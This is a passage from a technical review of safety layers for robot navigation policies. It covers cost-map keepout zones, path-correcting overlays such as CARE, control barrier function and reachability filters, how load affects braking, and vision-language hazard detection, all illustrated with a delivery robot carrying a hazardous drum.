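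According to Nav2's guide, the planner goes around a keepout zone that is only in the global map. If the zone is only in the local map, the robot will not enter it, but its route may still lead there. The guide recommends putting the zone in both maps, though it allows the global map alone where clipping a corner does no harm. Rule 1 needs both. For a robot already inside the zone, Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* describes an override that replaces the value marking the zone as closed with a high but passable one, 252 by default, to get the robot out as soon as possible. This helps the robot leave the charging area, as it must, but while the override is active, routes through the area are penalized and not forbidden.

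Cost maps can encode other rules besides closures. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second map to limit speed, with the value of the cell under the robot setting the local planner's speed cap. That would suit the speed limit in Rule 2, provided that the map follows people as they move. The same system encodes instructions such as "keep right" as a cost that rises from one side of an area to the other. Changing the shape of that rise changed how strictly the robot followed the instruction, so two sites with the same rule and the same highest cost could see different behaviour. The robot reached its goal and obeyed every instruction in 80% to 90% of runs, compared with at most 70% for the three other systems tested. This planner was also classical.

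### Why a camera-based policy needs something more

A policy such as ViNT or GNM steers by camera images and has no input for a cost map. If an operator closes the charging area on the map, the images and the policy's waypoints stay the same. The map can affect the robot only if another component uses it to change the policy's goals, its proposed path or the final command.

Bastian, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *ODG-NoMaD*, did this with the proposed path. NoMaD is a diffusion policy, which starts from random waypoints and refines them into a path over a series of steps. It can explore without a goal picture, but then it wanders. Bastian and colleagues built a map from an overhead depth camera, used a classical planner to find a route, and split that route into straight legs. During the last refinement steps, their software nudged NoMaD's waypoints towards the direction of the current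 leg, without changing the policy's weights.

The steering correction follows the gradient of a cost that depends only on the angle between each step of the path and the desired direction, so it turns the path without stretching it. A simpler cost that rewarded progress in the desired direction lengthened the steps and pushed the waypoints outside the range NoMaD had learned.

In a simulated office, over three runs on each of three routes, NoMaD reached the target in three of nine runs by wandering and in all nine with guidance. After the team added obstacles that were not on the map, the guided robot still reached the target every time, but it collided in every run because it followed the planned direction straight into the obstacles. Adding a check based on the robot's depth camera ended the collisions. The check rejected every heading with an obstacle in the next 1.2 m and chose among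 the others mainly by how little they departed from the plan. The robot should avoid a keepout zone in the same way if the zone is drawn as an obstacle in the check's local grid, but Bastian and colleagues did not test this.

The strength of the guidance needs tuning. *NaviDiffusor* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) steers a diffusion policy away from obstacles and, where the goal is a point, towards that point. Stronger guidance brought the paths closer to the goal but made them more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives if the first choice is blocked. At a suitable strength, guidance raised the same policy's success rate from 52% to 100% in simulated indoor scenes with extra obstacles. *NavCMPO* (2026) reports that one guiding step worked best for its policy, while several steps corrected too much and made the path unstable.

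### CARE: turning the proposed path

Other overlays wait until the policy has finished its proposal. The clearest real-world test is by Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, whose module works with any camera-based policy that returns waypoints. They attached it to the public versions of NoMaD and ViNT without retraining either. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained network estimates depth from the same camera picture that the policy receives. CARE projects the result onto the floor as a set of obstacle points up to about 1 m away.
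2. At every proposed waypoint, CARE computes a repulsive force from these points. The force falls with the cube of the distance, so a point at half the distance counts eight times as much.
3. CARE takes the waypoint with the strongest force and converts the direction of that force into an angle. It clips the angle to at most 45° to either side and rotates the whole path by the result.
4. If the new heading is more than 30° away from straight ahead, the robot turns on the spot. Otherwise it drives and turns at once.

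CARE leaves the policy's path unchanged when the depth estimate shows no obstacle within range. This guarantee is weaker than that of an ideal safety filter, which never alters a safe command. CARE does not check whether the proposed path would hit anything before correcting it. The correction angle also depends on the direction of the force, not its strength, so an obstacle that the path already clears can still turn the robot.

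The main test took place in a 24 m corridor. NoMaD and ViNT followed a chain of photographs taken before the team put 15 boxes in the way. Three small robots drove at up to 0.2 m/s, and the team tested each combination of robot and policy on ten arrangements of boxes. Each entry gives the result without and with CARE.

| Robot and policy | Collisions per run | Runs that reached the goal | Mean time |
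|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot, NoMaD | 0.7 → 0.0 | 50% → 90% | 133 → 136 s |
| LoCoBot, ViNT | 0.4 → 0.0 | 50% → 80% | 130 → 135 s |
| TurtleBot4, NoMaD | 0.7 → 0.3 | 20% → 50% | 127 → 149 s |
| TurtleBot4, ViNT | 0.2 → 0.1 | 70% → 100% | 134 → 146 s |
| RoboMaster, NoMaD | 0.8 → 0.1 | 30% → 80% | 126 → 147 s |
| RoboMaster, ViNT | 1.0 → 0.2 | 50% → 80% | 126 → 156 s |

Path lengths grew by at most 4.27%, but travel times grew by up to 23.89%. The robots evidently spent most of the extra time turning or driving slowly rather than taking detours. This delay may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but it would not show up in a comparison of routes alone.

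Ten runs per combination of robot and policy is a small sample. An increase from five arrivals to nine, as on the LoCoBot with NoMaD, would occur by chance about one time in seven. The consistency across combinations is more convincing, since all six improved and total arrivals rose from 27 to 48 out of 60 runs. The arrival rate includes runs in which the robot hit something on the way, so it equals the rate of safe success only on the LoCoBot, which had no collisions with CARE. That robot still failed to reach the goal in one run with NoMaD and two with ViNT.

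The results were stronger in a separate test with people, in which someone stepped out from the side, overtook the robot and stopped in front of it, or walked straight towards it. The LoCoBot collided in 55 of 60 runs without CARE and in none of 60 with it. However, CARE cannot meet Rule 2, which requires a lower speed within 2 m, because its depth range is about 1 m.

Kim and colleagues report no runs with CARE in the same corridor without boxes. They ran only the baseline policies there, to check their installation, and NoMaD and ViNT each reached the goal without a collision in all ten runs. An operator would look first at this setting to see whether the overlay leaves good behaviour unchanged. With boxes in the way, the baseline policies failed so often that a large change in their behaviour was bound to be an improvement.

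### How far a correction may go

Kim and colleagues clip the rotation to at most 45° so that the robot does not stray too far from its goal or receive a waypoint behind it. A path that pointed straight ahead therefore keeps at least 71% of its forward progress after the correction, since cos 45° is about 0.71. Clipping limits how much each correction distorts the path, but many small turns can still add up to a different route.

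Clipping CARE's steering correction at 45° also limits how much safety it can add. If the robot is heading straight for a long wall, a 45° turn still leaves it approaching the wall at 71% of its original speed. It would have to turn 90° to drive alongside the wall, and further to drive away from it. CARE gains some time by turning on the spot, but the policy then proposes a new path from the new view, which may lead back to the wall. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CARE may be unable to fully correct a path that leads directly at an obstacle. Like the surcharge on a map, the clip caps how much the safety rule can interfere with the task, however great the danger.

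A safety layer that makes only modest corrections can be made safer by letting it stop the robot when no correction works. *SaferPath* (Zhang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) stretches or shrinks the proposed path lengthwise and sideways, and looks for the version closest to the original that stays on free floor. This preserves the path's general shape, but it cannot bend a straight path, because a sideways offset of zero stays zero at any scale. If no version is safe, the robot makes an emergency stop and turns towards open space until one is. In simulated narrow corridors, with 50 runs per condition, ViNT alone never reached the goal and had 4.04 collisions per run. With the layer but without the emergency stop, it succeeded in 70% of runs and had 1.14 collisions per run. Adding the stop raised success to 80% and reduced collisions to 0.16 per run. Stopping more often did not reduce success here,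 because the alternative was to follow a path that the layer had already found unsafe.

CARE and SaferPath both detect physical obstacles in the camera image, so neither would treat an open door to the charging area as something to avoid. To enforce Rule 1 with either method, an engineer would have to add artificial obstacle points along the edge of the area, placed according to the robot's position on its map. CARE would then steer the loaded robot away from the door on most approaches. To keep the robot out on every approach, the site would still need a filter on the motion commands that can stop it at the edge, whatever path the policy proposes.

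## Hard constraints on every motion command

A filter on the motion commands can enforce Rule 1 only if it acts while the robot can still stop. The main practical difficulty is working out when that is. The most common design uses a barrier function, and the filter for Rule 1 can be derived in a few lines.

### The smallest correction

Let h be the distance in metres from the front of the loaded robot to the edge of the charging area, positive outside the area and negative inside. Rule 1 then requires h ≥ 0 at all times. This edge already includes the margin for position error. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise places the limits for a heavy robot arm a set margin inside the real wall and ceiling.

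The condition h ≥ 0 can't be used directly to choose a command, because no command changes the distance instantly. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses α, a rate in units of 1/s. The robot may approach the area quickly when it is far away, slowly when it is near, and not at all at the edge. If it always approaches as fast as the condition allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Any slower approach leaves h larger, so a robot that starts outside the area stays outside.

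Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such conditions with performance goals in a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a controller can solve afresh at every update. In a safety filter, the program looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's own. Take a robot that can move in any direction, with the charging area straight ahead. Its forward speed is v, its sideways speed is w, and the policy proposes v_p and w_p. Since dh/dt = −v, the program is:

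minimise (v − v_p)² + (w − w_p)², subject to v ≤ αh

Suppose h = 0.4 m and α = 1 per second, and the policy commands 1.0 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways. The constraint limits the forward speed to at most 0.4 m/s. It does not involve the sideways speed w, so changing w would only move the command further from the policy's. The filter therefore reduces the forward speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.3 m/s.

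*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this correction that works in any direction. If the policy would approach the zone faster than αh, the formula removes the excess speed from the command (0.6 m/s in the example). Otherwise, the command passes unchanged.

At ten commands per second, the robot holds 0.4 m/s for a tenth of a second, so h falls to 0.36 m and the next speed limit is 0.36 m/s. Each step uses up at most a tenth of the remaining distance. Hsu and colleagues give the general condition that α must be smaller than the number of updates per second, which here is ten.

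Many delivery robots can't move sideways, so their motion commands consist of a forward speed and a turning rate. Turning does not move the point midway between the driven wheels, so a filter that measures h from that point can only slow the robot down. For the filter to steer as well, the engineer has to measure h from a point further forward, which moves sideways when the robot turns.

### Why a heavier load means more interference

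The derivation assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed instantly. A real robot takes time to brake, and it must decelerate at αv to follow the filter's limit v = αh. At 1 m/s with α = 1, it starts slowing 1 m from the edge and must initially brake at 1 m/s².

Suppose the empty robot weighs 40 kg and its motors can brake it at no more than 1 m/s². With a 60 kg drum on board, the same force has to slow 100 kg, so the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s² and needs v²/2a = 1.25 m to stop from 1 m/s. The filter still starts braking only 1 m from the edge, so the robot crosses the edge at about 0.45 m/s and stops 0.25 m inside the zone, even though every command from the filter was correct according to its formula.

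To prevent this, α must be at most the available braking deceleration divided by the speed, which is 0.4 per second. The slowdown then starts 2.5 m from the edge instead of 1 m. Over that extra 1.5 m, the filter alters forward commands that it would have passed if the robot were empty. The site could instead cap the loaded robot's speed at 0.4 m/s and keep α = 1. The filter would then act only in the last 0.4 m, but the whole trip would be slower.

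Molnar and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In their proof, the robot's speed controller reduces the gap between actual and commanded speed at a rate of λ per second. The robot stays safe if α is smaller than λ and it starts far enough from the edge to absorb its initial speed error. In their simulation of a point robot among obstacles, α = 0.1 and 0.2 were safe, while 0.5 and 1 led to violations. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) reports the same pattern on a real robot arm with λ = 5. Values of α up to 4 kept the arm within its limits, but 10, 20 and 30 did not. A heavy load tends to lower λ, because the same motors need longer to change the robot's speed.

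The filter therefore needs the load's weight as well as its hazard class. If the weight isn't recorded, the robot can estimate the load's effect while moving. *Decentralized Geometric Control for Cable-Suspended Payload Transport with Adaptive Mass Estimation* (2026) does this for drones that carry a load on cables. As the estimated disturbance grows, the safety margin increases and the filter acts earlier.

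### Recoverability and the fallback controller

The safe set consists of the states from which the robot can recover. At 1 m/s and one metre from the edge, the loaded robot has already left that set, and no filter can keep it safe. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better measure for Rule 1 is d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the edge. This is the distance that would remain after full braking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* extends this reasoning to the robot's heading, its sensor range and the motion of obstacles.

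If an engineer adds the braking limit to the quadratic program but leaves α too high, the program can become unsolvable. One metre from the edge, the barrier condition requires 1 m/s² and the motors allow 0.4, so no command meets both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that rule out such conflicts in advance for robots with linear equations of motion. Leaving the limit out only hides the conflict, because the filter can then issue commands the motors can't carry out. In *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (2026), a simulated robot kept clear of the obstacle in all five test cases, but the filter produced control inputs as high as 149 in the model's units, which the simulation did not cap.

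Another common remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the program violate the barrier condition for a very large penalty so that it always returns some command. But this turns the hard constraint into a soft one. If a filter has several constraints, the engineer can at least choose which to relax first, as the designers of the cable-carrying drones did.

A fallback controller avoids the difficulty in a different way. The filter passes a command only if the fallback could still keep the rule after the robot executes it. That check succeeded one step ago, so the fallback is still available now, though the filter may never use it. Hsu and colleagues prove that this argument covers all the main types of safety filter, provided that the fallback passes the check when the robot starts.

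Their simplest example fits Rule 1 well. A robot moves through a building it has only partly mapped, and its filter rejects any command after which the robot could not stop on floor known to be free. The robot never leaves this floor if it starts at rest there and its position and braking are known exactly. An engineer can enforce Rule 1 by marking the charging area as not free. At 1 m/s, the loaded robot travels 0.1 m between commands and needs 1.25 m to stop, so the filter starts braking once less than 1.35 m of free floor remains ahead.

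Braking is a weaker fallback for Rule 2 because people move. Suppose the loaded robot drives at 1 m/s and someone walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. Slowing to 0.5 m/s takes 1.25 seconds, in which the robot covers 0.94 m and the person 1.88 m, so the robot must start braking when the person is still about 4.8 m away. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf at 3 m, braking can no longer prevent a violation of Rule 2, and the robot should have approached the shelf more slowly. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that check whether the robot would detect a hidden person in time.

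### Computing ahead or simulating as the robot drives

A barrier function needs a suitable h, which is easy to find for one straight edge but hard to find for a robot with many moving parts. **Reachability analysis** replaces this guesswork with a computation. Before the robot drives, software calculates for every state how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it made the best possible moves under the worst possible disturbances. A state is recoverable if the robot would not break the rule even in this worst case.

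For the drum on a level floor, reachability analysis again gives the braking formula. The robot can stop in time from 1.25 m at 1 m/s and from 0.31 m at 0.5 m/s, while the barrier with α = 0.4 requires 2.5 m and 1.25 m at those speeds. Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set, so it leaves the policy the most freedom.

This approach takes a lot of computation. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used a grid of about 5.1 million points to cover a 2 × 5.6 m enclosure for a simulated car with only three state variables (two position coordinates and heading). At a hundred points per variable, six variables would need a trillion points, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

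Neural networks can approximate the result for more complex robots, and one of these methods handles systems with up to 13 state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains networks to learn only a correction, which the filter subtracts from the measured distance to an obstacle. The correction is never negative, so the filter never counts the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, however inaccurate the network is. The filter may still count a robot as safe when it is approaching an obstacle too fast.

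At every step while the robot drives, **predictive filters** simulate the policy's command followed by a safe continuation. The simplest filters try one fixed fallback, such as braking. More elaborate ones search for a plan that begins as close as possible to the policy's command, stays within the rules and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. These filters don't need a recomputed grid when a permit expires or an aisle closes. However, the simulation must cover the time the robot needs to stop, which is 2.5 seconds when it is loaded and moving at 1 m/s, and must finish before the next command is due.

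| Filter | What it needs to know about the robot | What its guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | How commands change h, how hard the robot can brake and how well it follows commands | A permitted command must exist in every state of the safe set |
| Reachability analysis | A motion model with few variables, limits on the commands and bounds on disturbances | The real disturbances stay within the bounds, and the grid or network is accurate |
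| Predictive filter | A motion model that runs fast enough, a fallback and a set of safe end states | The simulation matches reality or allows for its error, and the fallback works |

Rule 1 involves only one edge and one braking rate, so any of the three filters could enforce it. Whichever filter the site chooses, the guarantee covers only the quantities in the rule. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, 2025) shows, with numerical examples, that a barrier filter can satisfy its constraint while other parts of the system's state grow without limit. On a delivery robot, the equivalent might be liquid in the drum that sloshes harder with every correction while the distance to the charging area still satisfies the rule.

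### Switching or blending

A switching filter leaves the policy's commands unchanged until the last safe moment, then switches to the fallback. A blending filter, such as the barrier filter, intervenes earlier and more gradually, changing each command only as much as needed for safety.

For the loaded robot at 1 m/s, the switching filter's braking check acts at 1.35 m and the barrier filter with α = 0.4 acts at 2.5 m. The barrier filter therefore alters about 15 commands before the switching filter would alter any, but its corrections start small and don't affect sideways motion, whereas full braking discards the whole command. Switching can also make the robot jerk. Hsu and colleagues warn of chatter near the edge of the safe set, where control alternates between the fallback and a policy that keeps commanding motion out of the set.

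Late switching leaves little room for delay. Suppose a filter based on reachability analysis switches at exactly 1.25 m. If it checks the robot at 1.26 m, it lets the policy continue, and by the next check the robot is at 1.16 m and can no longer stop in time. To prevent this, Borquez enlarges the unsafe set to include every state from which the robot could enter it within one update, assuming the worst possible command. In Borquez's simulated example, the car hit an obstacle with the original filter but avoided it with the enlarged set.

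The two approaches can be combined in a filter that leaves the policy alone until the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable states, then applies the smallest sufficient correction instead of full braking. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes a filter that is guaranteed to leave the original controller's commands unchanged throughout a region the engineer specifies, but its design must meet stricter conditions. None of these filters guarantees that the robot will reach its goal. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a barrier filter can create new resting points, where the robot stands still short of its goal.

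### Filters on trained navigation policies

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to policies that steer by 15 coarse distance readings, the robot's position and the target's relative position. During training, software records situations where the policy acts unsafely. A verification tool then searches around each one and marks, with high statistical confidence, the regions where the policy is likely to collide. The barrier keeps the robot away from these regions and from detected obstacles, using a quadratic program that changes the speed and turning rate as little as possible.

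In simulation, no policy collided across 100 trajectories when using the filter, and every policy reached its goal more often than without it. On a real TurtleBot3, success rose from 72.7% to 100% and collisions fell from 24.9% to zero. Collisions accounted for almost all the failures without the filter, so preventing them could improve both figures. The real-world averages come from ten trajectories with three trained copies of the policy. Even if that means 30 runs, zero collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 10%.

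The perfect record is good experimental evidence, but it does not follow from a proof. The constraint for the TurtleBot3 assumes that turning immediately changes the robot's distance from an obstacle, whereas in the motion model that Marzari and colleagues use, turning changes only the heading.

Lin, Peng and Bansal, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, built a reachability filter for a four-legged robot that works without a map of the obstacles. A neural network takes a lidar scan, the robot's position and heading, and a bound on disturbances, and estimates how safe the current state is. They trained the network on exact solutions for 1,000 random layouts. To allow for the network's errors, the filter treats any estimate of 0.49 m or less as unsafe. This margin keeps dangerous overestimates to at most 1% of cases in the validation data.

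They tested the filter on top of three navigation methods, with 100 simulated trials each. The robot had to cross 10 m of ground with four round obstacles, while its payload and the floor friction varied. The two planners in the table are not learned, but they drive a learned walking controller. Each entry gives the result without the filter, then with it, and the last two columns cover successful runs only.

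| Navigation | Success | Collisions | Mean speed | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy (ABS-Agile) | 75% → 91% | 25% → 9% | 2.10 → 1.22 m/s | 59% of the time |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 72% → 100% | 28% → 0% | 1.36 → 0.97 m/s | 42% of the time |
| Planner that heads straight for the goal | 20% → 91% | 80% → 8% | 1.70 → 1.04 m/s | 47% of the time |

The success rate rose in every row, but the learned policy's behaviour changed. Its speed fell by 42%, and the filter was active more than half the time. ABS-Agile controls the robot end to end and issues no speed command that a filter could adjust, so a separate planner and recovery controller drove the robot during interventions. Without the 0.49 m margin, the filter was active only 28% of the time and the robot averaged 1.70 m/s, but the success rate fell to 81%.

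To get the real robot through narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to remove the margin and ignore all lidar readings outside a 90° cone in front. They suspect that the network performed poorly there because its training layouts had scattered obstacles and no walls. The aisles of a chemical store would probably cause the same problem. Yoo and colleagues' camera-only filter needs no localisation, but they leave transfer to unseen environments and other policies for future work.

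### Slippery floors

A wet floor reduces braking just as a heavy load does, but it can't be looked up in a shipping record. Lin and colleagues' filter compares where the robot should be after the last two seconds with where it is, and widens its disturbance bound when the two differ. In their hardware tests, the robot had to cross an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. ABS-Agile succeeded in one of ten runs on the oil without the filter and in eight with it. Across all five controllers, successful runs with the filter rose from 2 to 40 out of 50 on the oil, and from 19 to 47 on the normal floor. Nine runs on the oil still ended in a collision. Lin and colleagues note that the estimate takes time to react, so the robot can hit something before the filter adapts.

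A filter that relies on a wrong estimate of the floor can be worse than no filter. When Lin and colleagues switched off the disturbance estimate in simulation, ABS-Agile had a 40% success rate and a 35% collision rate, compared with 75% and 25% without a filter. The filter was active 62% of the time in the successful runs, so it interfered often and still failed to protect the robot.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, tested the same weakness on a ramp. A four-legged robot had to walk along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide that sloped to one side and was covered with slippery plates. Its controller was hand-written, not learned, and had a target speed of 1 m/s. The robot consistently slid over the side boundary, both without a filter and with a naive barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. Mestres and colleagues then recorded 5,000 steps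 on the course to measure how far the robot slipped, and built a filter that allowed for the slipping. The new filter succeeded in four of five runs.

The test had only five runs, and the robot received its position from an external tracking system, which most warehouses lack. The filter also learned about slipping from data collected on the test course. But the contrast with the naive filter is clear, because both filters used the same barrier function and differed only in their allowance for disturbance.

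The guarantee is probabilistic and weakens as a run gets longer. If the condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. In the simulations, δ was 0.1 and a run had 20 steps, or two seconds, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe was only 12%. The actual results were far better. For a ten-minute delivery with ten commands a second, a 99% guarantee would require a failure probability of about one in 600,000 per step. Establishing a rate that low from 5,000 recorded steps would take strong assumptions about the floor.

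### When looking further ahead makes things worse

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) applies a predictive filter to a frozen walking policy. The policy turns a list of planned footsteps into joint commands 50 times a second. About three times a second, the filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative footsteps and selects a safer sequence that is still close to the original plan. The filter edits only the policy's input, not its weights or joint commands.

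The obstacles in the main test resembled phones, packages and cables on the floor, which the robot must not step on. In simulation, the filter reduced contact with them to about 30 time steps per run. It allowed fewer contacts and changed the planned footsteps less than either a barrier filter or a reachability filter. Those two filters used a much simpler model of the robot, so the results are better evidence of the value of detailed physics than of how the three families of filter compare.

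More computation did not always help. When Shirwatkar and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds from three to six in one version, violations in the planned footsteps fell from 9.1 to 6.5, but actual contacts rose from 28.6 to 45.8 time steps. The search took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, and the robot had already moved by the time it finished. Extending the prediction from four footsteps to eight also raised contacts, from 31.0 to 40.2. All the runs on a real robot finished successfully, but the robot was connected by cable to an external computer and the obstacles' positions were known in advance.

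Shield-Loco treats collisions as large penalties in its search, so its constraint is soft by the definitions used here, and Shirwatkar and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an intermediate step, even though the planned footholds were safe. A command filter for the drum has the same problem, because the actual motion can differ from the plan. The braking check needs only one short calculation per command, so a site can run it ten times a second and leave slower searches for better routes to a separate planner.

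## Hazards the robot has to recognise for itself

A motion filter can enforce a rule only where the software has information that the rule applies. It can stop the loaded robot at the charging area because the map shows that area, but the map won't show a puddle that formed under a leaking drum five minutes ago. The information can come from load records, surveyed zones or cameras, and all three can be wrong.

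### Records, maps and cameras

A robot that uses a load record doesn't have to perceive the hazard itself, but people fill in the record and can make mistakes. In 2024, government inspectors in seven countries found deficiencies in 11.39% of 77,688 shipping containers, according to ICHCA's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*. Placards or markings were deficient on 4,373 containers, and documents were deficient for 913. The World Shipping Council, which compiled the figures, lists undeclared and misdeclared dangerous goods among the faults. Inspectors may have picked suspicious containers, and a site that fills its own drums should make fewer errors. Faulty markings were almost five times as common as faulty documents, which is some reason to trust the record over a camera that reads labels.

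The robot also can't tell from a missing label whether a container is hazardous. Under OSHA's *Laboratory Safety Labeling and Transfer of Chemicals* (2011), a worker who fills a portable container and uses up the contents in the same shift doesn't have to label it. The Washington Administrative Code's *Handle drums and containers safely* requires people to treat an unlabelled drum as hazardous until somebody has positively identified its contents. A robot that follows this rule will sometimes take an unnecessary detour while carrying a drum that holds only water.

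Surveyed zones give the most precise hazard boundaries, since anyone can check an edge with a tape measure. They fail when the site changes or the robot's position estimate is wrong, and they cannot cover a spill or caution tape across an aisle. To recognise these hazards, the robot needs a camera and usually a vision-language model, an AI model that can search images for things described in ordinary words.

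### Missed and oversized hazards

Suppose a puddle of solvent 0.8 m wide lies against one wall of a 2.4 m aisle, leaving 1.6 m free. The robot needs 1.3 m, including its margins. If the camera system misses the puddle, the filter passes every command and the robot may drive through the solvent. The log then shows no interventions, just as it would if the overlay had preserved the policy perfectly.

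If the system instead estimates the puddle to be twice its actual width, the free strip shrinks to 0.8 m and the filter stops the robot in front of an open aisle. Anyone watching would think that the policy had failed to find a route or that the filter was too strict, although both worked as designed.

A system can also score well on a test while missing most hazards. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small open models could label 34,912 recorded frames from navigating robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored almost as well. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any of the 96 configurations. The labels depended on the distance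 to people and obstacles, not on hazardous materials, and larger models may do much better. Site operators should still check what share of real hazards a system finds before they look at its accuracy.

Broad questions about hazards tend to produce false alarms. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) argues that systems that ask a model for hazards at regular intervals often force detours around objects that look dangerous but pose no threat to that robot. In driving scenes, *Vision and Language* (2026) found fewer false alarms with prompts that named a category of hazard than with a single broad "hazard" prompt. For the chemical store, asking about "liquid on the floor" is probably better than asking about "anything dangerous".

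### Constraints added while the robot drives

An operator who sees the spill can tell the robot about it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A detector called OWLv2 draws a box around the thing described, and the system uses depth camera data to find the patch of floor the box covers. It then adds that patch to the forbidden area and updates a reachability filter, starting from the previous solution to reduce computation.

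The robots used a classical planner, which treated forbidden areas as a high penalty. Santos and colleagues compared it with and without the spoken constraint, and with the filter added:

| Scene | Planner without the constraint | Planner with the constraint, no filter | Constraint and filter | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated home gym | Entered the forbidden area | Collided | Obeyed and reached the goal | 24% |
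| Simulated hallway with a rug | Drove over the rug | Drove over the rug | Obeyed and reached the goal | 62% |
| Real LoCoBot, caution tape | Cut through the taped area | Collided | Obeyed and reached the goal | 29% |

Knowing about the zone was therefore not enough without a filter. In the two simulated scenes, a filter without the spoken constraint did no better, because the mapping software treated the rug and the exercise mat as free floor. Each comparison kept the start, goal and instruction fixed, so the table shows that the method can work but not how often.

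The real robot took 26.2 seconds instead of 17.6 when it obeyed the rule. Part of the extra time was unavoidable because the quickest route ran through the tape, but the test doesn't separate that part from any avoidable delay.

The wording of the instruction changed the size of the zone. When Santos and colleagues asked the simulated robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the zone had 0.83 times its true area. With "exercise station", it had 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. The filter needed about three seconds to incorporate a new constraint in the gym, and an instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late to keep the robot out completely. The filter could then only steer the robot out as fast as possible.

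### Where the lost runs went

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extended this approach to more kinds of rule. A language model, GPT-4o, turns each instruction into a short template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Rule 2 would fit the template, with "person" as the object, 2 m as the buffer and 0.5 m/s as the maximum speed. However, the method assumes a static environment, so it would need changes to handle a walking person.

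Two image models then locate the object. One can find almost anything a phrase describes but outlines it only roughly. The other draws accurate outlines but doesn't connect them to the phrase. The software keeps the accurately outlined regions that overlap enough with the rough outline, adds depth, and builds a map of the object as the robot moves.

The predictive filter simulates 50 command sequences in each of two rounds and looks for the one whose worst moment is the safest. Feng and colleagues built a switching version and a blending one. Blending gave smoother driving under speed rules but took 10 milliseconds per decision instead of 2. Neither version formally guarantees that the robot will stay safe.

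Feng and colleagues ran five simulated trials per instruction and counted a success only if the robot reached its goal and obeyed every constraint. They also distinguished perception timeouts, in which an oversized zone blocked the way, from filter timeouts, in which the filter kept overriding the planner although a feasible path existed.

| Kind of rule | Runs | Success | Rule obeyed | Perception timeouts | Filter timeouts |
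|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation ("avoid going beneath the table") | 25 | 92% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| Speed ("move slowly near the sofa") | 30 | 90% | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| Buffer zone ("maintain 0.25 m margin from cars") | 10 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Combined rules | 15 | 73% | 93% | 13% | 7% |
| Vague intention ("be extra careful near stairs") | 10 | 60% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In 20 further runs with plain exclusion zones, such as a swimming pool, the robot never entered a zone, but 5% of runs ended in a perception timeout and 5% in a filter timeout. Across all 110 runs, the percentages work out to seven timeouts of each kind and three runs in which the robot broke the rule, so most failures were failures to arrive. The 20% figures for vague intentions represent only two runs each.

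A comparison with the older method isolates the effect of perception more clearly. Feng and colleagues ran their own filter with the box-based perception of Santos and colleagues. On the exclusion zones, perception timeouts rose from 5% to 45%, and the share of runs that respected the zone fell from 100% to 70%. The rougher perception blocked free floor and let the robot into places it should have avoided. These failures came from perception, so loosening the filter would not have addressed their cause.

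A real TurtleBot 2 in a cluttered office was given the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". With a filter that accounted only for physical obstacles, the robot tried to pass under the desk. The box-based method timed out, and the new system reached the goal without going under the desk.

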